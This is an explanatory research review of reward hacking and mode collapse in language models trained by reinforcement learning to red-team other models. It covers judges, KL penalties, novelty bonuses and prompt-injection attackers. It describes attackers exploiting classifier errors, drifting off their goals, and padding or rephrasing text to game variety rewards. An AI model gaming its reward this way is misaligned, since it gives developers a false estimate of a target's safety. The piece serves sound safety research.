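# Reward hacking when a model is trained toward harmful behavior

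## How a model is trained to attack, and what counts as cheating

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program scores it with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call this number a proxy reward because it only stands in for what they want. Sometimes training raises the reward without achieving what it stands for, which is called reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting bonus items and never follows the course.

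Some researchers train models toward harm on purpose, mostly for red teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. People did this by hand at first, which is slow and expensive. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used a second language model instead, and researchers have since scaled the method up greatly. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker built at OpenAI whose training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind the company's recent production models.

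Models trained to attack other models also hack their rewards. An attacker can earn a high score with prompts that are nonsensical, off-topic or harmless, or by repeating one attack that works. The score of such a degenerate attacker does not accurately measure the other model's weakness.

### The training loop

Three models take part. The attacker model writes inputs meant to make another model misbehave. The target model receives them. A judge, which is a classifier or a further language model, decides whether the target's reply is harmful. One turn of the loop has four steps, which Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, set out as follows:

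1. The attacker writes a prompt, *x*.
2. The target answers with a reply, *y*.
3. The judge returns a score, *R*(*y*), for instance the probability that the reply is toxic.
4. A training algorithm updates the attacker so that prompts like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

Some judges read only the reply, so they cannot tell whether it is relevant to the prompt. The judge in Yun and colleagues' experiments reads both.

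*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) provides an example of step 4. An attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful behaviors from a public benchmark, and the judge marked each prompt 1 for success or 0 for failure. For each group of 16, the algorithm subtracted the group's average mark from each prompt's mark and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the update makes the wording of the four successes more likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group. The success mark was the entire reward in these runs, so a prompt's reward did not depend on whether it differed from the other 15.

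The usual objective has a second term. In the form that Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, give it, training looks for the attacker π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected score, which is the judge's average score over the attacker's prompts and the target's replies. In the second, π<sub>ref</sub> is a reference model, normally the attacker before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the attacker's probabilities for text have moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two agree and increases as they differ more. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The KL penalty is meant to keep the prompts readable, since without it training can drift into gibberish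 that the judge happens to score highly.

Yun and colleagues also write down the ideal solution to this objective, and it is worth a look because it shows what the penalty leaves out. The best attacker writes each prompt with probability

$$p(x) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\big(\bar{R}(x)/\beta\big)$$

where R̄(*x*) is the average score that prompt *x* earns. Take β = 0.1. A prompt that always scores 1 gains a factor of *e*¹⁰, about 22,000, over a prompt that always scores 0. Two prompts that both always score 1 gain the same factor. So if the reference model would write one of them a hundred times as often as the other, the ideal attacker does too. The penalty holds the attacker near ordinary language, but it does nothing to spread the attacker's output over all the attacks that work.

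In the loop described above, an attacker draws harmful output from another model. Other researchers train a model to be harmful itself. In *Reverse Constitutional AI*, for example, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model for the toxicity of its own replies. In this setup, the prompts come from a fixed list and the model in training writes *y*, with no separate target. The model can therefore shape every word of the text the judge scores, whereas an attacker can influence that text only through the target, which may refuse or misunderstand.

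Researchers usually report attack results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack counts as successful. This rate depends on the number of attempts allowed and on the judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Tava's untrained attacker broke 3.8% of the test behaviors on the first try and 23.1% when it had eight tries, with no change in either model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from an "oracle", an ideal criterion such as an expert's ruling on whether the reply broke a stated policy. An ASR counts the judge's verdicts, but people use it to draw conclusions about the oracle's. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, did not treat a high ASR as stronger evidence when the judge or the number of attempts was unclear.

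### Reward hacking and over-optimization

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Call a way of behaving a policy. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where *J* is the total reward a policy can expect. Moving from π to π′ raises the score and makes the real result worse. Their illustration is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the owner rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would rather have the two rooms. If the owner rewards both attic and bedroom, no such reversal exists and the proxy is safe, even though it still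 omits the kitchen.

Safe proxies of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that once every randomized policy is allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. By that standard, every imperfect judge is hackable. But hackability only means that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this does not determine whether the policy produced by training will do well or badly.

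*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. The classic measurement is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Human labels were too expensive to trace the whole curve, so they replaced the human labelers with a large reward model, which is a model trained on comparisons to score texts. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of texts labeled by this "gold" model, then optimized a language model's answers against one of the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. With the simplest method, which draws many answers and keeps the top-scoring one, the gold score followed *d*(*a* − *bd*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model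 and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. It acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a comparable result for image generators, where runs with and without the penalty hacked in similar ways once they had reached similar rewards. The penalty in the attacker's objective may therefore delay hacking more than prevent it.

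These definitions apply whether the goal is good or harmful. Skalse and colleagues' condition depends only on how the two rewards rank policies, and swapping the rewards leaves it unchanged. Its inequalities keep the same form when the true reward is the harm an attacker actually elicits and the proxy is the judge's score. Gao and colleagues' gold model could have ranked texts by cruelty, and their account of over-optimization would still apply. The training objective also has the same form for either kind of goal. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for an ordinary chatbot, with a model of human preferences in place of the attacker's judge.

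The "true reward" is whatever the people running the training want from the model. If they want toxicity, a toxic model is a success rather than a case of reward hacking, even though most developers want the opposite. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) deals with the general case. If someone trains a model on the exact negative of the true reward, the true reward falls, but this isn't hacking because the negative was never a reasonable proxy.

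Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward on the behavior of a starting policy, but optimizing the proxy pushes the true reward below that policy's level. This is a demanding test for attackers. If an attacker's measured success climbs from 5% to 90% while its real success rises from 5% to 10%, it has not hacked its reward by this definition, because its real success still improved. Most people would say it has. A looser sense of the term, in which the score rises without the achievement it stands for, fits the literature on attackers better. Beigi and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both use the term roughly that way.

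### False success and narrow success

Suppose a company wants to know how easily its chatbot can be provoked into insulting people. It trains two attackers and collects 100 prompts from each. For each attacker, the judge counts 90 of the chatbot's replies as insulting, so both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%.

An employee reads the first attacker's 90 successes. In 85 of them, the chatbot is politely explaining why some old insult is offensive, and the judge counted the reply as harmful because of the quoted word. Only the other 5 are insults. This is *false success*, in which the judge counts harmless replies as harmful. The 85 are false positives, so the judge's precision, the share of counted replies that really are harmful, is 5 in 90, or about 6%. The second attacker's 90 successes are all real insults, but all 90 prompts are requests for the same rude poem, each about a different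 profession. This is *narrow success*, in which the judge is right every time but the company has learned of only one weakness.

With the first attacker, the company believes the chatbot is far ruder than it is. With the second, it may block the poem, see the ASR fall to nearly zero, and wrongly conclude that the chatbot is now safe.

In real runs, attackers often succeed with a narrow range of attacks. In the 2022 work that started the method, 78% of one attacker's questions contained the same word. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured variety as the average distance in meaning between attacks on the same behavior, relative to the untrained attacker. After 24 updates, three runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their starting variety, while the share of behaviors broken on the first try had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. Scoring attacks one at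 a time cannot reveal this loss of variety because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains, each output from a collapsed model is good on the measured scale and the fault appears only in the set as a whole.

The two failures can also occur together. In Tava's runs, the same classifier determined both the reward and the reported success rate, and no person checked its classifications. Some of those increasingly similar successes may therefore be false.

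Researchers agree that false success is reward hacking but disagree about narrow success, usually called mode collapse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists mode collapse among the forms of hacking in image generators, and *GARDO* (2025) calls lost diversity a significant consequence of hacking. For attackers, the argument for counting it as hacking is that red teaming is meant to find many weaknesses. Yun and colleagues say that red teaming is not a pure reward-maximization problem. On that view, a reward based only on success leaves out half the goal, and an attacker that repeats itself exploits the omission.

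The opposing case is that nothing has been exploited, because an attacker that succeeds every time with one prompt has perfectly solved the problem it was set. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collapse follows from maximizing average reward, however accurate the reward may be. Their proof, for an idealized learner, relies on the fact that training pushes each outcome in proportion to its advantage over the average reward multiplied by its current probability. Say an attacker writes one working attack 30% of the time, another 20% of the time, and failures the rest, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.5, so both working attacks have an advantage of 0.5, but their pushes are 0.15 and 0.10. The more common attack therefore gains more probability, although it is no better.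 *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* adds that with a weak KL penalty and equal rewards, even the ideal solution tends to be concentrated. Tava's records fit this account, since the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks in all 72 updates examined, though Tava does not claim to have established a single cause.

Other work treats reward hacking and collapse as separate problems that can occur together. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes a case where hacking caused the collapse, in which a slide-making agent discovered a tool that always reported success and then used almost nothing else. Wallace and colleagues list validity and diversity as separate requirements for an attacker. They use "cheating" only in connection with validity, where an attacker edits something a real adversary could not reach, and they give such attacks zero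 reward.

Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, whether the poem-writing attacker is reward hacking depends on what counts as one episode. If an episode is a single attack, no reward can measure variety, because variety is a property of the whole batch. If an episode is a batch of a hundred attacks, and the true reward is the number of different weaknesses found, the attacker is clearly hacking. So the dispute is largely about whether the score was meant to measure if a target can be broken or how many ways there are to break it. A narrow attacker is a good test of the first but a poor test of the second.

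Whatever narrow success is called, it needs a different remedy from false success. A more careful judge reduces false success. For example, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) multiplies its judge's scores together, so a fluent prompt that strays from its assigned objective earns almost nothing. But the same judge would give full marks to the hundredth copy of an attack that works. Reducing this repetition requires a reward that compares attacks with one another, such as a bonus for novelty.

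The definitions apply equally to harmful and helpful goals. Whether a harmful objective changes how hacking looks, how often it happens, or what harm it does is an empirical question, but there are reasons to think it might. A toxicity classifier makes different mistakes from a model of human taste. Early in training, the target also refuses nearly everything (about 4% of the untrained attacker's prompts worked in Tava's experiment), so exploiting a judge's mistakes may be the easiest way to earn reward. When a chatbot hacks its reward, some users will complain about the bad answers, but an attacker has no users to complain. Its developers are left with a wrong estimate of how much attack the target can withstand, and they may have no other estimate to compare it with.

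## An attacker rewarded for offensive replies settles on one question

Training one language model to attack another goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A hand-written text before each conversation described the chatbot as respectful, polite and inclusive. The attacker was the same Gopher model with a different opening text. The researchers trained a smaller Gopher model as the judge, using conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots. From the question and the reply, the judge estimated the probability *r* that the reply was offensive. The researchers counted a reply as offensive if *r* was at least 0.5.

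### Four ways to write a test question

The attacker wrote only questions that could open small talk. In zero-shot generation, the researchers gave the attacker the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. They collected 500,000 different questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. In few-shot generation, they added five of these questions to the list as examples, strongly favoring those that had drawn offensive replies. In supervised learning, they trained the attacker to imitate the questions that had drawn offensive replies, and stopped after one pass through the data to preserve variety.

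Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model. The reward was −log(1 − *r*), where *r* is the classifier's score for the reply, so a score of 0.5 earned 0.7, 0.9 earned 2.3 and 0.99 earned 4.6. Output without a question mark earned −3. The training loss weighted the KL penalty by α and the reward term by 1 − α, and the researchers tried three values of α.

They compared the methods on 2,598 questions each, matching the number of opening questions that people had written for the conversations used to train the classifier. One measure of variety, Self-BLEU, scores how much each question's wording overlaps with that of the others, so a higher score means more repetition. Another measure is the share of three-word sequences that are unique.

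| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| People | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

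With the strongest penalty, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning wrote questions almost as varied as the supervised model's, and it did slightly better than the paid humans. Most of the variety disappeared between α = 0.4 and α = 0.35. At α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and they typically asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Some made no sense, including one that offered a choice between being invisible and being invisible.

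The attacker had been trained on this topic before reinforcement learning began. It started as the supervised model, which had trained on the successful zero-shot questions. When Perez and colleagues sorted those questions into 100 clusters, one cluster was about what the chatbot would do if it could act without consequences, and its examples included becoming invisible. The chatbot's answers on this topic were fairly mild. Among its replies to the zero-shot questions, the classifier flagged 46.3% of those that mentioned invisibility, and the published examples are about spying on people or getting away with things.

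A higher success rate did not always require this much repetition. A smaller attacker, with 7 billion parameters, was given few-shot examples chosen almost entirely from the most successful questions. It drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time, close to the rate in the mildest reinforcement-learning run, but 79.1% of its three-word sequences were unique. However, 36.1% of its questions were themselves offensive, compared with 13.5% in the reinforcement-learning run. No attacker that relied on examples alone came near 42%.

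### Why a weaker penalty narrows the output

Written out in full, the earlier formula for the ideal attacker, π\*, is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x)/\beta\big)$$

where *R*(*x*) is the average reward for question *x* and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Solving this equation for *R*(*x*) and putting the result into the training objective gives

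$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every attacker π. The second subtracts a quantity that is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the unique best attacker. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). The starting model is the prior belief, the reward supplies the evidence, and β determines how much the evidence counts.

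For two questions *a* and *b*, *Z* cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Dividing the DeepMind loss by 1 − α puts it in the standard form, with β = α/(1 − α). The strongest penalty, α = 0.4, corresponds to β ≈ 0.67, and the weakest, α = 0.3, to β ≈ 0.43.

Suppose 2% of the starting model's questions are about invisibility and the other 98% are about hobbies. The classifier scores every reply about invisibility at 0.9 and every reply about hobbies at 0.2. The rewards are 2.30 and 0.22, a gap of 2.08.

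- With β ≈ 0.67, the odds of an invisibility question rise by a factor of exp(2.08/0.67), or about 23. Its share goes from 2% to 32%.
- With β ≈ 0.43, the factor is 128, and the share is 72%.

These topics and scores are invented, and a real training run may stop well short of the optimum. But the example shows that a modest change in the penalty can have a large effect, because the reward gap is divided by β inside an exponential. Researchers often use much smaller values of β than this example does. At β = 0.001, which *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes as common, a reward gap of 0.1 between two texts that started out equally likely makes the higher-scoring one more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely as the other.

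When replies earn equal rewards, training leaves their relative proportions as they were in the starting model. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, tested such a case with a toy model that chose among 100 actions, two separate groups of which earned equal rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning kept both groups at every positive KL weight they tried.

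The DeepMind attacker earned twice as much reward for a reply scored at 0.99 for offensiveness as for one scored at 0.9, although each counted as one offensive reply in the success rate. Training therefore favored the questions whose replies were flagged most confidently over others that also drew offensive replies.

Real models can also collapse onto one output when all successful outputs earn the same reward. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) argues that a language model can easily put nearly all its probability on one successful text, but may be unable to represent a distribution that covers all successful texts in the right proportions. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, success matters more than staying close to that model, so training moves toward the concentrated solution.

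Dymetman illustrates this with a model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and earns a reward of 1 when the first and last symbols match. Nine sequences qualify. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before, so it cannot compare the last with the first, but it can always succeed by repeating the same symbol. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The ideal solution would have given a total of about 49% to the six successful sequences that don't repeat a single symbol throughout. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. A 280-billion-parameter model is also far less limited than this toy model, so it is unclear how much this mechanism contributed to the invisibility questions.

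On either account, the penalty counteracts a pressure that the reward term creates. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the penalty's weight needs careful tuning, which fits the abrupt loss of variety between the first two DeepMind settings.

### A replication with smaller models

In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) repeated the experiment with public models. Their attacker was a version of GPT-2 with about 770 million parameters, and their target was the chatbot BlenderBot. Zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 1.67% of the time, and few-shot questions 14.7%.

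They then trained two supervised attackers, one on the successful zero-shot questions and one on the successful few-shot questions, and continued each with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning barely raised the first attacker's success rate, from 3.71% to 4.15%, but raised the second's from 42.05% to 68.91%. Even before reinforcement learning, the second attacker was about ten times as successful as the first was after it.

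So the gain from reinforcement learning depended heavily on the starting model. This is expected from the formula, in which the reward only reweights the starting model's own probabilities. It also has a practical reason, since training can reinforce only the questions that the attacker writes, and an attacker that succeeds once in 27 tries supplies few successful examples.

The narrowing was just as uneven. In the weaker run, the questions became more varied, with Self-BLEU falling from 45.0 to 38.8. In the stronger run, they became less varied, with Self-BLEU rising from 51.0 to 59.5, and 83% of the attacker's lines contained the same sexual word. Collapse onto a single word therefore happened again with a different attacker, target and word. But Srivastava and colleagues had noticed such words appearing often in the few-shot questions, before any reinforcement learning, so the theme came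 from the earlier stages, as it had at DeepMind.

Two runs are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that attackers with high success rates tend to ask a narrow range of questions. They also suggest that an attacker whose success rate doesn't rise may keep asking varied questions only because training has changed it so little.

### Did the attacker hack its reward?

The researchers rewarded offensive replies and got them, according to the classifier. They also knew the effect of a weaker penalty, which they describe as "sacrificing diversity for expected reward". They present the range of attackers as useful because varied questions help find many failures and difficult ones help imitate a hostile user. Such a user would have good reason to repeat a question that works.

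Korbak and colleagues, who include the DeepMind study's lead author, give a more general reason not to call this hacking. Like Sinha and colleagues, they hold that even a perfect reward would not prevent collapse if training only maximized the average reward.

By that argument, the scoring of each reply is not at fault, but the training objective could still be. Korbak and colleagues themselves call the objective flawed because it ignores how a model's output is distributed. The DeepMind team wanted varied questions in order "to catch diverse failure modes and maximize test coverage", but their reward did not measure coverage, and the KL penalty was a weak substitute. The α = 0.3 attacker succeeded almost five times as often as the supervised model, but its share of unique three-word sequences was less than half as large. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and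 Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this pattern in the language of reward hacking, stating that reinforcement learning makes attackers "overfit to the reward". Its remedy is one of several later attempts to reward variety directly.

The 78% figure is not enough to determine how much coverage the attacker lost. Of its questions, 42.3% succeeded and only 22% lacked the word "invisible", so at least 48% of its successes came from questions with that word. The rest may have come from questions without it. If one in six of those questions worked, the attacker found as many failures outside its main topic, per question asked across all topics, as the zero-shot method found in total. Those failures would probably have been less varied, though, because the attacker repeated its wording so much.

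The zero-shot questions had the lowest success rate in the study, but they produced much of the useful diagnostic information. Offensive replies to them led the researchers to a joke about dyslexic people that occurs 546 times in Gopher's training data, which suggested a specific fix. They also drew 1,709 replies that copied at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. An attacker rewarded for offensiveness earns nothing for finding leaks of that kind.

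The researchers had said they wanted coverage, and by that standard the α = 0.3 attacker hacked its reward in the loose sense, because its score rose while its coverage got worse. It still succeeded as an imitation of a hostile user. The DeepMind team was not misled, because it reported variety alongside the success rate and had several other attackers for comparison.

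## Rewards for variety, and how attackers earn them without it

The DeepMind attacker that kept generating questions about being invisible received no extra reward for changing the subject. In 2024 researchers began to reward variety directly. One group added a bonus for prompts unlike earlier ones, and another gave the attacker many different goals and then rewarded it for using new approaches to each.

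### A bonus for novelty

Hong and colleagues borrowed the idea of curiosity from other work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns extra reward for reaching situations it has not met before. They extended the usual objective to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda_E H(\pi) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{wording}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x)$$

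The first two terms are the judge's score and the KL penalty. *H*(π) is the attacker's entropy, which is higher when its choice of words is more random. The two bonuses compare the new prompt *x* with every prompt the attacker has written since training began. The wording bonus is the negative of Self-BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences. The meaning bonus is the negative of the cosine similarity between the new prompt's embedding and the earlier ones. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Both bonuses fall as the attacker repeats a prompt, which lowers the reward even for a successful attack.

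Hong and colleagues trained a small attacker, with 137 million parameters, on two kinds of task. In the first, it added a few words to the opening of a film review, and the target continued the text. The attacker trained with the bonuses drew about as many toxic replies as one trained without them, and its prompts were more varied. In the second, the attacker wrote requests for two models trained to follow instructions. With the bonuses, its prompts were again more varied and also drew more toxic replies, perhaps because effective prompts were harder to find and exploring helped.

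Simpler changes were less effective. Hong and colleagues found no weight on the KL penalty that gave both high success and high variety. Sampling the attacker's words more randomly increased variety, but less than the bonuses did. They also tested an earlier proposal to reward variety in the target's replies. The attacker trained this way kept asking nearly the same question and got different answers.

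The gain in variety is less certain than it looks, because the study measured variety with Self-BLEU and embedding distance, the same kinds of measure that the bonuses rewarded. Some of the successes are doubtful too. Against Llama 2, a chatbot Meta trained to avoid toxic replies, the attacker found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier rated as toxic. The four examples in the main text scored between 51% and 94% for toxicity, but the replies are polite and confused, and the highest-scoring one explains that a language model can't become a doctor.

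Hong and colleagues do not call these false positives, though most readers probably would. Four examples are too few to show how many of the 196 were real. Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to provoke the same chatbot, and none of their 100 prompts drew a reply that scored above 50%. They took this as a sign that automated red teaming is strong. The replies may also have scored low because people trying to provoke real insults have no reason to ask the odd questions that confuse a classifier.

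### Many goals, and several attempts at each

Alex Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, divided the problem in two. A language model first produces thousands of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging success. In a harmless example, the goal is to make the target urge its user to exercise daily, and the question is whether the reply does so. A single attacker then trains on all the goals. In the full method it makes five attempts at each goal, with its earlier attempts in view, and each attempt earns

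$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{variety}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

The example term applies only to the first attempt. It rewards closeness to a sample attack written for that goal, which helps to keep attacks on different goals apart. The variety term applies from the second attempt on. For attempt *T* it is

$$R_{\text{variety}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \mathrm{sim}\big(s(x_t),\, s(x_T)\big)$$

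so it depends on the most similar earlier attempt. Here *s*(*x*) is the embedding of an attempt after subtracting the part that lies along the embeddings of the goals. The remainder is meant to reflect the style of the attack more than its topic. Because the terms multiply, a novel attempt that fails earns little. Hong and colleagues' bonuses add to the reward even when the attack fails.

Beutel and colleagues trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. They compared six attackers on attacks meant to draw unsafe replies. The table gives the average cosine distance between attacks, first for the whole embedding and then for style alone.

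| Attacker | Success | Overall variety | Style variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals, several attempts, variety reward on style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

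The new method kept most of the success and recovered much of the style variety. The novelty bonus result is unreliable because its success rate varied by ±42 percentage points across three training runs.

However, the success rates in the table come from OpenAI's general moderation classifier, which flags any unsafe content. The attacker's success reward was the average of that classifier's score and the answer to the goal's own question. An attacker could therefore earn up to half of the success reward by ignoring its goal and provoking other unsafe content, and the attackers largely did this. The success rate measured by the goals' own questions was only 15% with one attempt per goal and 3% with several. The successful attacks had little of the variety in the list of goals.

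The same method worked better for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the target reads. No general classifier can recognize a successful injection, so the only measure of success was the question specific to each goal. The trained attackers achieved their assigned goals 32% to 42% of the time. Their overall variety was 0.20 or 0.21, compared with 0.23 for the untrained model.

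### The bonus as a second proxy

A variety reward is itself a proxy, because researchers want attacks that expose different weaknesses but reward differences between texts. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could easily raise its measured variety by adding arbitrary text, which is one reason their reward penalizes length. They also found that attacks from the model trained with a novelty bonus seemed varied by their measures but were "fairly uniform to the human eye".

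*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in two recent prompt-injection attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding differences in wording and in embeddings, but *PIPETTE* reports that the attacker earned these bonuses by changing letter case, rephrasing, or putting irrelevant text in front of the same strategy. PISmith rewards randomness in word choice instead, but reduces that reward once attacks succeed often enough.

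To measure strategies rather than wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm condensed the descriptions into a list of recurring strategies. Another language model rated, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from a separate collection. If an attacker keeps discovering strategies that other attackers use, this rating should rise during training. RL-Hammer's rating leveled off near 0.20 against one target and 0.35 against another. PISmith's rating stopped rising or gradually fell after the first two of nine measurements.

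This mattered when the researchers used the attacks to train a more resistant target. Against one model, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. PISmith also supplied more successful attacks, 7,132 compared with 4,282. Yet after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks still succeeded against the model on 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. In three other comparisons, with a different model or training method, the results differed by only one or two of the 40 test tasks. The evidence that PISmith's larger collection gave worse protection therefore comes mainly from one comparison, but the results support the weaker conclusion that a higher success rate does not by itself produce better training data.

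Embedding distance has another flaw: it depends more on what a prompt requests than on the strategy it uses. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CoFiBreak* with prompts for 50 harmful requests, varying either the request or the strategy. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, prompts that made the same request through different strategies had an average similarity of 0.65, while prompts that used the same strategy for different requests averaged 0.35. Other combinations of embedding model and strategy list gave the same pattern, with ranges of 0.55 to 0.65 and 0.35 to 0.40.

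As distances, the first pair of figures is 0.35 and 0.65, so an attacker that uses one strategy for every request would appear almost twice as varied as one that tries many strategies on a single request. Raw embedding distance therefore mostly measures the topic. Song and colleagues remove the request's contribution from the embeddings before rewarding distance, much as Beutel and colleagues did. Another solution is to compare only attacks that make the same request.

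### How attacks narrow when only success counts

Chris Tava's two studies from November 2026 use that second solution. They follow attackers whose reward contains no term for variety, which shows what a variety bonus would have to counteract. Tava measures diversity retention, which is the average distance between attacks on the same behavior, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means no loss of variety.

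Tava's first study trained attacker and target together in three runs. After every two updates to the attacker, the target learned to refuse a sample of the attacks that had just succeeded. Retention ended at about 0.6 in each run, but in two of them it first rose, to 1.41 and 1.66.

The kinds of attack also changed. Across the three runs, the share of successful attacks that presented the request as fiction or as a hypothetical case rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. The final share varied by run, at 79%, 63% and 32%, but the run with the lowest share lost as much variety as the others. Attacks of each kind can become more alike even while several kinds remain in use.

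Part of the decline came from length, because the attacks grew longer in all three runs and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, final retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The study also ended early, partly for budget reasons and after Tava had seen low retention in every run. Stopping after seeing such results can make them look firmer than they are.

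These runs had no comparison group, so they could not show why the attacks narrowed. Tava's second study trained three attackers for 24 iterations each, starting from the same model with the same random seed. In the co-trained arm, the target learned alongside the attacker, as before. In the frozen-target arm, the target never changed. In the half-rate arm, the target learned but the attacker's learning rate was halved. Tava measured success in all three arms against the original, untrained target.

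| | Co-trained | Frozen target | Half rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with retention below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Successful attacks at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
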